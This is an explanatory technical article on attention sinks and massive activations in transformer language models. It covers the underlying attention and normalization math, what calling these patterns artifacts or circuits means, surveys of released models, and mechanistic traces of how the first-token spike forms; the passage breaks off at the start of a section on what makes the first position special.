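# Attention Sinks and Massive Activations: Architectural Artifacts or Functional Circuits?

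## Attention sinks, massive activations and three meanings of artifact

Attention sinks and massive activations are two patterns in trained transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Through a mechanism called attention, each token draws information from other tokens in proportions that the model computes for each text. An attention sink is a token position, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention from many other positions regardless of its content. A transformer represents each token internally as a list of numbers, and a massive activation is an entry orders of magnitude larger than is typical. The two patterns often occur on the same tokens. They appear in models of many makes and sizes, although nobody designed the models to produce them.

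Attention sinks are easy to see in an attention map, a grid with a row for each token that is reading and a column for each token it can read from. Brighter cells mean more attention. Many maps have a bright vertical stripe at the far left, which shows heavy attention to the first token regardless of the sentence's meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the pattern in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They averaged the maps of Llama-2-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model, over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. In the two lowest layers, recent tokens drew the most attention. Above those, the first token dominated in every layer and head. When the team replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, the model attended heavily to the line breaks, so the position mattered more than the word in it.

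Massive activations are visible when a model's activation values are plotted. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) fed short sentences to the same model and examined a middle layer, which held about 40,000 numbers with a median size of about 0.2. At most four were far larger than the rest, and the largest two were 2,622 and 1,547. These outliers were always in the same two channels (a channel is one place in the list of numbers that describes a token), on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Their definition of a massive activation, which they call loose, is a value above 100 that is also at least about 1,000 times the median.

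Researchers disagree about what these patterns are for. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, call their joint appearance largely an "architectural artifact". Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, place the extreme values in "outlier circuits" and write that they are "not incidental artifacts". Whether these claims contradict each other depends on what "artifact" means, and working that out requires a rough understanding of how attention works.

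### How a transformer computes attention

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can run to hundreds in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and revises it layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, called the residual stream, of the original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results to it. A value stays in the stream unless a later block adds its negative, so a value of 2,000 that an early block writes can persist through most of the network. After the last layer, the model converts each token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

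An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs separately. From each token a head computes three shorter vectors by means of learned matrices. They are the query, the key and the value. Queries and keys settle how much attention goes where, and the value is the content that attention carries. The head scores token $j$ for token $i$ by multiplying the query of $i$ with the key of $j$, and the softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

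$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp(s_{ik})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $o_i$ is the head's output for token $i$. Another learned matrix maps $o_i$ back to the width of the residual stream.

The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The sums in the formula run only over $j\le i$, a rule known as the causal mask. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, because a model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to it. The first token is therefore the only one that every position can attend to, and it can attend only to itself. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in this position, which carries no text.

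The other piece of machinery is normalization. Most current language models are pre-norm, meaning that each block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream but adds an unnormalized output to it. Nothing in this arrangement caps the size of the stream. The usual form of normalization, RMSNorm, rescales a vector $h$ to a fixed length:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{D}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

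where $D$ is the number of channels (models also apply a learned scale to each channel, which one can fold into the next matrix). Suppose a vector has 4,096 channels, all equal to 0.2. After RMSNorm they all equal 1. Now set one channel to 3,000. RMSNorm turns it into almost exactly 64 and shrinks every other channel to about 0.004, so that the next block receives the spike and practically nothing else. Whatever the token meant has all but vanished from the copy that the block reads, though it is still there in the residual stream.

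Researchers mostly use perplexity to judge whether a change has harmed a language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens that actually come next. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. When a paper reports that a pattern can be removed without harm, the evidence is usually perplexity, sometimes with results from a few standard tests. These measures cover only part of what the model can do.

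### A head with nothing to add

An attention head at the fourth token of a text has four keys. If none of the four tokens is relevant and all four scores are 0, softmax gives each key a weight of one quarter, and the head outputs the average of the four value vectors. Lowering all four scores to −10 leaves the weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, says that a softmax head cannot abstain, meaning that it adds something to the residual stream even when nothing in the text is relevant.

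A head can avoid this by putting most of its weight on a first token whose value vector is close to zero. If the first key scores 5 and the other three score 0, the first key gets 148/151 of the weight, or about 98%, since $e^5$ is about 148. Each of the others gets less than 1%. If the other three value vectors are no longer than 1, the head's output is no longer than about 0.02. This is a no-op, meaning that the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream for a given token. The head can still act on other tokens. If a later query matches one of the other keys with a score of 9 and the remaining scores stay the same, about 98% of the weight moves to that key, and the head passes on the corresponding value as usual.

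The small value vector is essential to the trick. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a bound that makes this exact. If a sink takes at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, then the sink's value vector satisfies

$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. For the head above, with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.02 and $V_{\max}=1$, the limit is about 0.04. Trained models do look like this in at least one respect: Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens.

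But a sink need not have a small value vector. If the vector is of ordinary size, the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink, which Fesser and colleagues call a broadcast. They trained small models on two artificial tasks to produce one sink of each kind. In the first task, a single head had to output zero for flagged tokens and reproduce the rest, and it learned a sink whose value vector shrank towards zero. In the second, a two-layer model had to add a transformed copy of one chosen token to every position, and it learned a sink with a value vector about as long as any other token's. Both sinks receive concentrated attention from many positions, so the attention map alone doesn't show whether a head is broadcasting or adding almost nothing.

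The same holds for the standard measure of how common sinks are. Gu and colleagues take each head and average the attention that position $k$ receives from all tokens able to read it,

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}a_{ik},$$

where $T$ is the length of the text. The sink ratio is the share of all heads in all layers for which $\alpha_k$ exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3, and $k$ is usually 1. For comparison, a head that spread its attention evenly over every token it could read would give the first position an average of only about 0.07 in a text of 64 tokens, the length that the team used. The length has to stay fixed because the ratio tends to fall as texts get longer. They settled on 0.3 because it is strict yet not very sensitive to length, and they concede that there is no principled way to find the best threshold. A hard cut-off has its own oddities, too. If every head went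 from an average of 0.31 to 0.29, the sink ratio would drop from 100% to zero while the model had hardly changed.

### What "circuit" and "artifact" assert

The word "circuit" came into this field from work on image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a computational subgraph of a network, made up of features (directions in the network's activity that represent something, such as a curve) and the weighted connections between them. The word is now used more loosely for a set of connected model components, which may be whole heads or blocks, said to carry out an identifiable computation. In both uses, calling a pattern part of a circuit implies that it contributes to a computation. Establishing this requires intervening on the model, because observing the pattern is not enough. Even then, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research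 on the internal workings of models, treats evidence that an intervention changes a behaviour as much weaker than an exact identification of the mechanism.

"Artifact" is the more slippery word, because it can assert any of the following.

- *Architectural origin*: the pattern appears or disappears with a design or training choice while the task stays the same.
- *Replaceability*: a model trained without the pattern performs as well.
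- *Inertness*: removing the pattern from an already trained model changes nothing that matters.

These meanings call for different experiments. Researchers can test architectural origin and replaceability by training new models under altered conditions and comparing them, and inertness by editing a trained model and observing the effect. The same phenomenon can be an artifact in one sense but not in another, as the four-key head shows.

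Suppose a finished model relies on that head and its sink. In 2023 Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, a change that Wang tests. The weights then no longer have to sum to one. If all four keys score −5, their weights total less than 3%, and the head outputs almost nothing without a sink. The sink therefore has an architectural origin and is replaceable for this job, but it is not inert in the original model. If the first token is deleted there, the three remaining keys, which have equal scores, take a third of the weight each. The head's output jumps from almost nothing to the full average of three value vectors, an input unlike any the later layers received in training.

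Conversely, a pattern could be inert but not replaceable. For example, it might stabilize early training and have no effect afterwards. Deleting it from the finished model would then do no harm, but a model trained without it might turn out worse.

Architectural origin is the weakest of the three claims, since much of what happens inside a trained network depends on some design choice. It is even compatible with a proof of necessity. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a softmax model must form a sink to solve a task that requires collecting information at a trigger token and outputting zero everywhere else. It also shows that attention built on ReLU, which does not force the weights to sum to one, solves the task with no sink. The sink is therefore necessary as long as the model uses softmax, and it is an artifact in the sense of architectural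 origin because it depends on that choice.

Much of the published argument shifts between these claims without separating them. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, describes two camps. The artifact camp's main evidence is that various design changes shrink massive activations with little or no loss in language modelling performance, which bears on architectural origin and replaceability. The functional camp offers theories about what the patterns accomplish, and Vemula also calls massive activations "load-bearing" because zeroing the largest few in a trained model makes it collapse. That collapse is evidence against inertness but doesn't show whether massive activations are replaceable. Sun, Chen and colleagues, who ran the zeroing experiment, also found that models trained with explicit bias terms in their attention don't develop massive activations.

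Vemula's own experiment shows how easy it is to confuse the meanings of "artifact". To test whether massive activations arise because the residual stream serves as both scratch space and the place where the answer accumulates, Vemula trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate stream for each purpose. Massive activations still appeared in the answer stream, smaller than before but more concentrated on the first token, and Vemula took this as evidence that they are functional. The result most directly shows that the double use of the stream is not their source, but it does not show that a model needs them. In the same comparison, models with an extra normalization of queries and keys had much weaker massive activations at about the same perplexity.

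Finding attention sinks and massive activations in many models also doesn't settle whether they are artifacts or functional circuits. Biologists had a similar difficulty with network motifs, which are small wiring patterns that occur more often in gene networks than in randomized ones.

The two verdicts quoted near the beginning do not yet contradict each other, because one concerns architectural origin and replaceability and the other concerns inertness. Sun, Canziani and colleagues use "architectural artifact" to mean that the pre-norm design makes sinks and massive activations occur together, and that either can be removed without a loss in language modelling. They still assign a function to each pattern. Su and colleagues deny that the outliers are incidental, and rely on interventions in trained models. In one of these, removing three of 6,144 feed-forward sub-blocks destroyed the sinks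 and left the model producing repetitive text. The two sides would contradict each other only if one asserted and the other denied the same claim about the same pattern.

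## Surveys of released models

Both camps make claims about transformers in general, so it matters how many kinds of transformer show the patterns. Researchers usually check by running text through a trained model and recording where the attention goes and how large the activations become.

### First reports

Signs of both patterns appeared in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that reads a whole passage at once and has no causal mask. According to a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues, many of BERT's heads attend to tokens with little or no content. Heads in the early layers favour the marker that opens the input, those in the middle layers favour the marker that separates sentences, and those in deeper layers favour punctuation. In 2021 Olga Kovaleva and colleagues reported that suppressing outlying values severely damages BERT-like models. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified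 View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, treat this result as early evidence that the outliers serve a function. In 2022 Tim Dettmers and colleagues described "outlier features" in larger language models.

Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks in 2023, while trying to make models run efficiently on very long texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues named massive activations a year later and distinguished them from outlier features. An outlier feature is a whole channel that is large for many tokens, while a massive activation is a single value in one channel of one token. A channel usually counts as an outlier feature if it has values above 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and on more than 6% of the tokens. By this test, the team found 10 outlier features in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, none of them in the channels that hold massive activations.

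### Models of the usual design

The best-known prevalence figures come from Gu and colleagues, who computed the sink ratio (the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3) for several released models. They measured it on natural text, on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and on a single random token repeated throughout the input.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
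|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Most sinks persist even when the text is meaningless, and switching among the 17 kinds of text in the Pile, a public training corpus, made a negligible difference. Content still has some effect, since Mistral-7B's sink ratio fell by over 20 percentage points on random tokens. The three models with zeros in the last column still have massive activations. In these models, a run of identical tokens produces identical internal vectors, so every token carries massive activations and attention spreads out among them, which reduces the sink ratio to zero. GPT2-XL adds a different learned vector at each position, which keeps the first token distinguishable from its copies.

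Model size has little effect on attention sinks. Gu and colleagues looked at five families of models and found sinks even in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. Larger models tended to have more sinks only within the Pythia family. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, also had little effect. The sink ratio moved by less than one percentage point in three Llama models, though it fell from 97.5% to 88.3% in Mistral-7B. Sinks therefore seem to form before instruction tuning.

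The most thorough count of massive activations comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who placed every vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models at the first position in turn. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations there, but the same items rarely did so at later positions. In Llama-2-7B, only 113 of 32,000 items developed none at the first position. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose input vectors had hardly moved from their random starting values. This is strong evidence that position triggers the massive activation and that the token's meaning has almost no effect.

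Massive activations can also occur after the first position. Sun, Chen and colleagues grouped models by which tokens are affected, and the three sizes of Llama-2 fell into different groups. In the 13-billion-parameter model, only the first token is affected. The 7-billion model adds the first full stop or line break, and the 70-billion model adds further punctuation and words such as "and" and "of". The largest value also varies, from 1,264 in Llama-2-13B to 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B and more than 15,000 in Llama-2-70B. Since the three Llama models have largely the same design, something else must determine which later tokens are affected.

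In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tracked attention sinks and massive activations layer by layer, running about 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Pythia, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Bloom families. In most of the models, the first token's vector suddenly grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in an early layer, and most heads in the middle layers attended to that token. Within each model, the growth occurred at the same layer for every prompt, but the share of heads with a sink varied with the prompt. Layer-to-layer changes in the vector's length and in the share of sink heads had an average correlation of 0.58, so the two are linked but far from interchangeable. The team found broadly the same pattern in three models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, but tested these on only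 one prompt.

Gemma 7B was the exception. All its tokens start with very long vectors, and the model shortens every vector except the first token's. The first token's vector therefore ends up longer than the rest, as in the other models, but a search for sudden growth in the early layers would miss this imbalance.

### Images and diffusion models

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in many of the vision transformers they examined, though less often than in language models. The values again sat in fixed channels, but the affected patch changed from image to image. Su, Zhang and colleagues report that attention sinks in these models fall on patches of plain background. Models that take both text and images can have sinks on both the opening text marker and an uninformative patch.

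Diffusion models produce their output by refining noise or masked text over many passes. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports massive activations in every layer of image generators of several sizes. Their magnitude depends on how far the refinement has gone and almost not at all on the text prompt. The paper also cites earlier work that found such values in the same channels across all the patches of an image. Those would be closer to outlier features than to massive activations, by the distinction drawn above. Diffusion models that write text also have attention sinks, but the survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues describes them as moving from one position to another.

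BERT and the vision transformers have sinks even though their tokens attend in both directions, so a sink doesn't require a causal mask. The mask may well explain, though, why the sink in ordinary language models stays on the first token. Like GPT and Llama, BERT and the vision transformers use softmax in their attention layers.

### Learned sinks, gates and linear attention

Since 2025, several developers have released models that change the components suspected of causing attention sinks and massive activations. OpenAI's gpt-oss models give each attention head a learned sink term, which can absorb attention in place of a real token. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has gates that can shrink a head's output. Qiu and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next with two more conventional models on the same inputs.

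| Model | Relevant change | Sink on first token | Massive activations | Residual sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | none | strong | above 1,000 in two channels | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | none | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen3-Next | gates | weaker | none (largest value 38.5) | yes |
| gpt-oss | learned sink term | none on real tokens | none | yes |

The team uses "residual sink" to mean a channel that is unusually large on nearly every token, whatever the text, similar to the outlier features reported earlier. Residual sinks appeared in all four models, including gpt-oss, where the other two patterns were apparently absent. In Qwen3-235B, channel 1423 holds a massive activation on the first token and a residual sink on most others. Sun, Chen and colleagues had found no such overlap in Llama-2.

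The row for gpt-oss is disputed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the model still has attention sinks at the first token, particularly in the middle layers, as well as massive activations. They suspect that the learned term is an incomplete substitute because it has no value vector, so the model cannot use it to add a constant to a head's output. Qiu and colleagues are themselves not quite consistent on this point, since they list gpt-oss in one caption among the models with some degree of attention sink.

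Part of the disagreement may come from gpt-oss's architecture. Yang and Song (2026) point out in *Before Attention Sinks Form* that every second layer can see only a window of recent tokens. Once the first token has dropped out of the window, those layers can't attend to it, while the layers with full attention still do. Qiu and colleagues averaged their attention maps over all layers, which would make a sink in half of them look weaker. This can't account for the missing massive activations, because large values in the residual stream persist from one layer to the next. But the two teams also used different measures, with Qiu and colleagues looking at the largest single values and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues at the length of the first token's whole vector. Until someone applies both measures to the same inputs, it will remain unclear whether gpt-oss has massive activations.

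Many recent models replace most of their softmax layers with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. This reduces the computation needed for long texts. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 12 released models that mix the two kinds of attention, known as hybrids. The models have between 1.2 and 397 billion parameters and come from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. The researchers found that massive activations in hybrids spike just before each full-attention layer and may then fall back, whereas in conventional models they appear early and stay nearly constant until the last few layers.

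The same team checked this on a public collection of research models that cover five types of linear attention and share one training recipe. In models with one full (softmax) attention layer in every twelve, the largest value in each run of linear layers occurred immediately before the full-attention layer at least 99.4% of the time, compared with about 9% expected by chance. Values dropped less between spikes in models with a higher proportion of full-attention layers. In 1.3-billion-parameter models of one type, the level between spikes averaged 18% of the neighbouring spikes when one layer in twelve had full attention, and 78% when one in three did. Large values thus seem to gather at the inputs to full-attention layers.

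The spikes also appear in Qwen3.5, whose full-attention layers have gates, although Qiu and colleagues had found no massive activations in the gated Qwen3-Next. Different measures may explain much of this discrepancy. The alignment score that Su, Sun and colleagues used records where the largest value occurs, so a peak of 38.5 would count as much as one of 3,000. They also note that the layout of the spikes was far more stable across checkpoints than their height. Gates may therefore shrink massive activations, sometimes until they are too small to be called massive, while leaving smaller spikes in the same places.

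In hybrid models, a sink can disappear from one full-attention layer to the next. Yang and Song tested Qwen3.6-27B, in which one layer in four has full attention, and counted a layer as having a sink if at least half its heads passed the 0.3 threshold. With 256-token texts, the sixteenth layer had a sink for 11 of 50 prompts, but the next full-attention layer had no sink for any prompt. The sink returned for 11 prompts much deeper in the network, then disappeared again at the following full-attention layer.

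Kimi K3, one of the largest open models of 2026, has no published figures for attention sinks or massive activations. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, observe that its technical report gives benchmark scores but no such measurements. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 69 linear layers and 24 gated full-attention layers, and it accepts a million tokens of text. It replaces the plain running sum of the residual stream with attention residuals, which control how much each layer takes from each earlier one.

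Studies of other models suggest that attention residuals affect attention sinks and massive activations differently. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) shows a pronounced first-token sink in models that use attention residuals, though the evidence is the attention map of one representative head. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) found no significant massive activations in such a model, while its conventional counterpart developed them after the seventh layer. Kimi K3 combines attention residuals with gates and linear layers, so neither result establishes whether it behaves the same way.

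### Sinks without attention in Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model, a type of network that has neither softmax nor attention weights. For each channel it carries a small state vector $h$ through the text and updates it at every token $t$:

$$h_t=e^{-a\Delta_t}\,h_{t-1}+\Delta_t\,b_t\,x_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the token's value in that channel, $a$ is a learned positive constant, and the model computes the vector $b_t$ and the positive gate $\Delta_t$ from the token. With $a=1$, a gate of 3 keeps 5% of the old state and writes the new token in strongly, while a gate of 0.05 keeps 95% of the old state.

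Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found that the gate opens unusually wide at the BOS token and at line breaks, and called this a "state sink". In Mamba-1, where every channel has its own gate, the share of channels that respond specifically to the BOS token rose from 19% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. In Mamba-2, where groups of channels share a gate, only 5% to 8% of the groups responded specifically to that token. They stress that the mechanism differs from an attention sink because the gates don't have to sum to one.

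A second report, *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026), describes a sink in another sense. It rewrites the output of a Mamba layer as a weighted sum over earlier tokens, which resembles attention except that the weights can be negative and have no fixed total. Nguyen and colleagues found that in Falcon-Mamba-7B, concentration on the first token increases with depth and dominates the later layers. They also analyze a simplified Mamba in which all channels share one gate and all layers have the same parameters. Under further conditions on the learned matrices, they prove that from almost any starting point the later tokens' vectors converge on the first token's direction or its exact opposite. The proof shows how such an attraction could arise but doesn't guarantee it in a trained model.

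The two accounts are hard to reconcile. By the formula above, a wide-open gate at a line break erases much of the state, including the first token's contribution. A state sink at line breaks should therefore weaken the first token's influence in the channels where the sink occurs.

It is also unclear which parts of the network make up the sink. Jiang and Zhang compared the units their test identified with those chosen by four other measures. They had predicted an overlap above 0.4 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match) for at least three of the four, but found overlaps between 0.07 and 0.15, when chance alone would give about 0.05. Mamba clearly treats opening and boundary tokens specially, but calling this an attention sink stretches the term, because Mamba has no fixed total of attention to divide among tokens.

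### What the counts leave open

The fall in the sink ratio on longer texts need not reflect a change in the model's behavior. Suppose a head always gives the first token a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. Over a text of 64 tokens, the first token receives 83% of the attention on average, and the head counts as a sink head. Over 2,048 tokens, the average is about 20% because the attention is spread across more tokens, and the head no longer counts. Yang and Song found a similar drop in Qwen3.6. With 64-token texts, 45 of 50 prompts produced a sink in at least one layer, but with 256-token texts only 27 did.

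Definitions of a sink also differ between papers. Gu and colleagues count sinks only at the first position, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues count them anywhere in the first half of the text, so their percentages are not comparable. One criterion in the survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues requires a token to receive far more attention than the average token, with 1,000 times as the example. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so the average token receives a total of one, and no token in a 64-token text can receive more than 64. Gu and colleagues' figures come from texts of that length, so none of those texts could contain a sink at the 1,000-fold threshold.

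Some results hold across different cut-offs. Yang and Song tried 24 combinations and found that the typical layer at which sinks first appear was always 4 in Qwen2.5 and always 7 in Qwen3, but varied between 6 and 11 in GLM-Z1.

Even with a better measure, comparing released models would not isolate the cause of differences in their sinks. Qwen3-Next has gates and weaker sinks than Qwen3-235B, but it also uses linear attention in most of its layers and came from a different training run. Similarly, gpt-oss differs from comparable models in its sliding windows and data as well as its learned sink term. For this reason, Rizwan and colleagues trained four small models instead of comparing released checkpoints. Conventional models, on the other hand, vary too little. All seven in the vocabulary test come from the Llama and Qwen families, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues note that Llama's design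 strongly influenced Qwen's. Because the architectures are nearly the same, the seven positive results are much weaker evidence than seven from independent designs would be.

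## Tracing the patterns inside trained models

Differences between released models have too many possible causes to isolate one, but within a single trained model a researcher can follow a token block by block and see where its vector changes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did this for several Llama and Qwen models, with Llama-2-7B as their main example. The first token's vector starts at an ordinary size, gains massive activations in an early feed-forward block, keeps them through the middle layers and loses them shortly before the output.

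### How the first token acquires its spike

Because the first token can attend only to itself, each head returns that token's own value vector, and the queries and keys have no effect. For this token, the whole attention block is a fixed linear map of the normalized vector $\tilde h$:

$$\text{Attention}(\tilde h)=M\tilde h,\qquad M=\sum_n O_nV_n ,$$

where $V_n$ is the matrix that produces the values of head $n$, and $O_n$ is the matrix that maps them back to the residual stream. $M$ is the same for every text. Later tokens receive a mixture of value vectors that changes with the words before them.

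Feed-forward blocks treat each token separately, so at every layer the first token's vector depends only on which token it is. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) ran eight prompts that all opened with the BOS token and found no variation in the vector at that position. The mask guarantees this result, and it also means the first token can't hold a summary of the text, since no information from later tokens reaches it.

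The jump in size comes from a feed-forward block. In Llama and Qwen models these blocks contain thousands of hidden units. Each unit takes two dot products with the token's vector, passes one of them through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the results. Output channel $k$ is a weighted sum over the units:

$$F(\tilde h)_k=\sum_i W_{ki}\,\text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot\tilde h)\,(u_i\cdot\tilde h),\qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

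SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost nothing. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B it changes little for the tokens that are about to spike. If one drops it from the formula, each unit contributes a product of two linear functions, and the sum is a quadratic form:

$$F(\tilde h)_k\approx\tilde h^{\top}S_k\,\tilde h,\qquad S_k=\tfrac12\sum_i W_{ki}\left(g_iu_i^{\top}+u_ig_i^{\top}\right).$$

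In the few channels that develop massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ is far larger than the rest. The matching unit eigenvector $s$ is nearly the same for all of these channels. If one keeps only this term, and recalls that RMSNorm gives $\tilde h$ a length of $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of channels, the output becomes

$$F(\tilde h)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2=\lambda_k\,D\cos^2\theta ,$$

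where $\theta$ is the angle between the token's vector and $s$. (The last line of the paper's derivation omits the squares.) Suppose that $D$ is 4,096 and $\lambda_k$ is 1. A vector pointing in a random direction has a squared cosine of about 1/4,096, so the block adds about 1 to the channel. A vector whose cosine with $s$ is 0.7 gets about 2,007. Since the affected channels share the direction $s$, they spike together, and the ratio between any two of them is the ratio of their eigenvalues, whichever token set them off.

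The formula doesn't explain why the first token's vector points towards $s$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute this to the fixed map $M$, which shifts the first token's vector in the same way in every text. In their vocabulary test, almost any token spikes when it comes first and few do elsewhere, which supports this explanation.

In Llama-2-7B, the spike appears in the second layer's feed-forward block, which is the fourth of 64 blocks. Later blocks add values to the same channels, but these values are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike, so it stays nearly constant. Block 62 then cancels the spike by writing values of about the same size and the opposite sign. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, with a spike in block 14 of 72 and cancellation in blocks 70 and 72. The matrices $S_k$ with unusually large entries occur only in the blocks that create or cancel the spike.

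Ruscio and colleagues measured the length of the whole vector and found a consistent pattern in Llama-3.2-3B. The length rises from 1.1 at the input to 594 by layer 5, stays within about one unit of that through layer 20, and falls to 248 at the last layer. In Mistral-7B, the length also jumps early and levels off, at about 265, but then rises to 326 at the last layer. This doesn't prove that Mistral lacks the cancelling step, because the total length doesn't show whether the original channels still account for it at the last layer.

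### How the spike produces a sink

An attention block reads the residual stream only after RMSNorm. Take a spike token with 4,096 channels that has 2,000 in one channel, 1,000 in another and values near 1 or −1 in the rest. Its length is

$$\sqrt{2000^2+1000^2+4094}\approx2237 .$$

RMSNorm multiplies every entry by 64/2,237. The two large entries become about 57 and 29, and the rest shrink to about 0.03. If a second spike token has the same two large entries but completely unrelated small ones, the cosine similarity between the two vectors could have been near zero before the spike but is above 0.999 after it, because the two large entries account for 99.9% of the squared length. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed this effect in Llama-2-7B, where spike tokens that had pointed in various directions ended up with cosine similarities close to 1.

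The key is a linear function of this normalized vector. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of the key matrix that belong to the two spike channels, then

$$k\approx57\,w_a+29\,w_b .$$

Both rows are fixed once training ends, so every spike token has almost the same key in every text. A head can therefore develop a sink by producing queries that share a component along that key's direction, because those queries will all score highly with the spike token. The value vector comes from the same normalized input, so the head's output from attending to the sink is also nearly constant. This fits both the no-op and the broadcast described earlier.

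Whether a given head has a sink depends on its queries. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared a head that has a sink with one that doesn't. In the sink head, ordinary queries lay closer to the spike token's key than to other keys. In the other head, they were about equally far from both. This comparison relies on a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the alignment between queries and the first token's key directly in the third layer of Llama-2-7B. In heads where that key lay along the main direction of the query matrix, nearly 100% of tokens had a positive score with the key.

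Li and colleagues also recorded what the attention block receives in that layer. The first token's largest normalized entry was 1.26, compared with an average of 0.005 for the others. The entry is much smaller than the 57 in the example because RMSNorm in real models also multiplies each channel by a learned scale, which the example omits. It is still roughly 260 times the average for the others.

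*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the same sequence in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, so its first token varies from text to text. The spike emerges in layer 7. The first token's vector then points in nearly the same direction across quite different tasks, and sinks appear in layer 8. The paper gives the normalization before the feed-forward block a larger role than Sun, Canziani and colleagues do. In layer 7, the learned scales of this normalization are largest in channels where much of the first token's vector is already concentrated, so it amplifies that token more than others before the feed-forward block.

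A nearly constant output can still carry some information. In Qwen2.5-3B, Ruscio and colleagues varied only the first word of a prompt and examined what sink-reading heads passed on to a later token. In two heads of layer 5, the first word explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the output's main axis. This variation is therefore systematic, but the percentages don't measure how large it is.

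A full stop or line break in the middle of a text can spike in a similar way. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the input vectors of these tokens line up with RMSNorm's learned scales, so they are longer than those of other tokens after normalization. In several early heads, such a token then attends mostly to itself, whatever precedes it. It receives little from its neighbours, much as if it were the first token, and the same linear maps move it towards $s$. The input vectors and the scales are both learned during training, which may be why Llama-2 models of different sizes spike on different punctuation despite their similar design.

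### What makes the first position special

The first token in a text is usually the BOS token, has the first position index, and can attend only to itself. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) separated these properties experimentally, measuring the sink ratio on 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens each.

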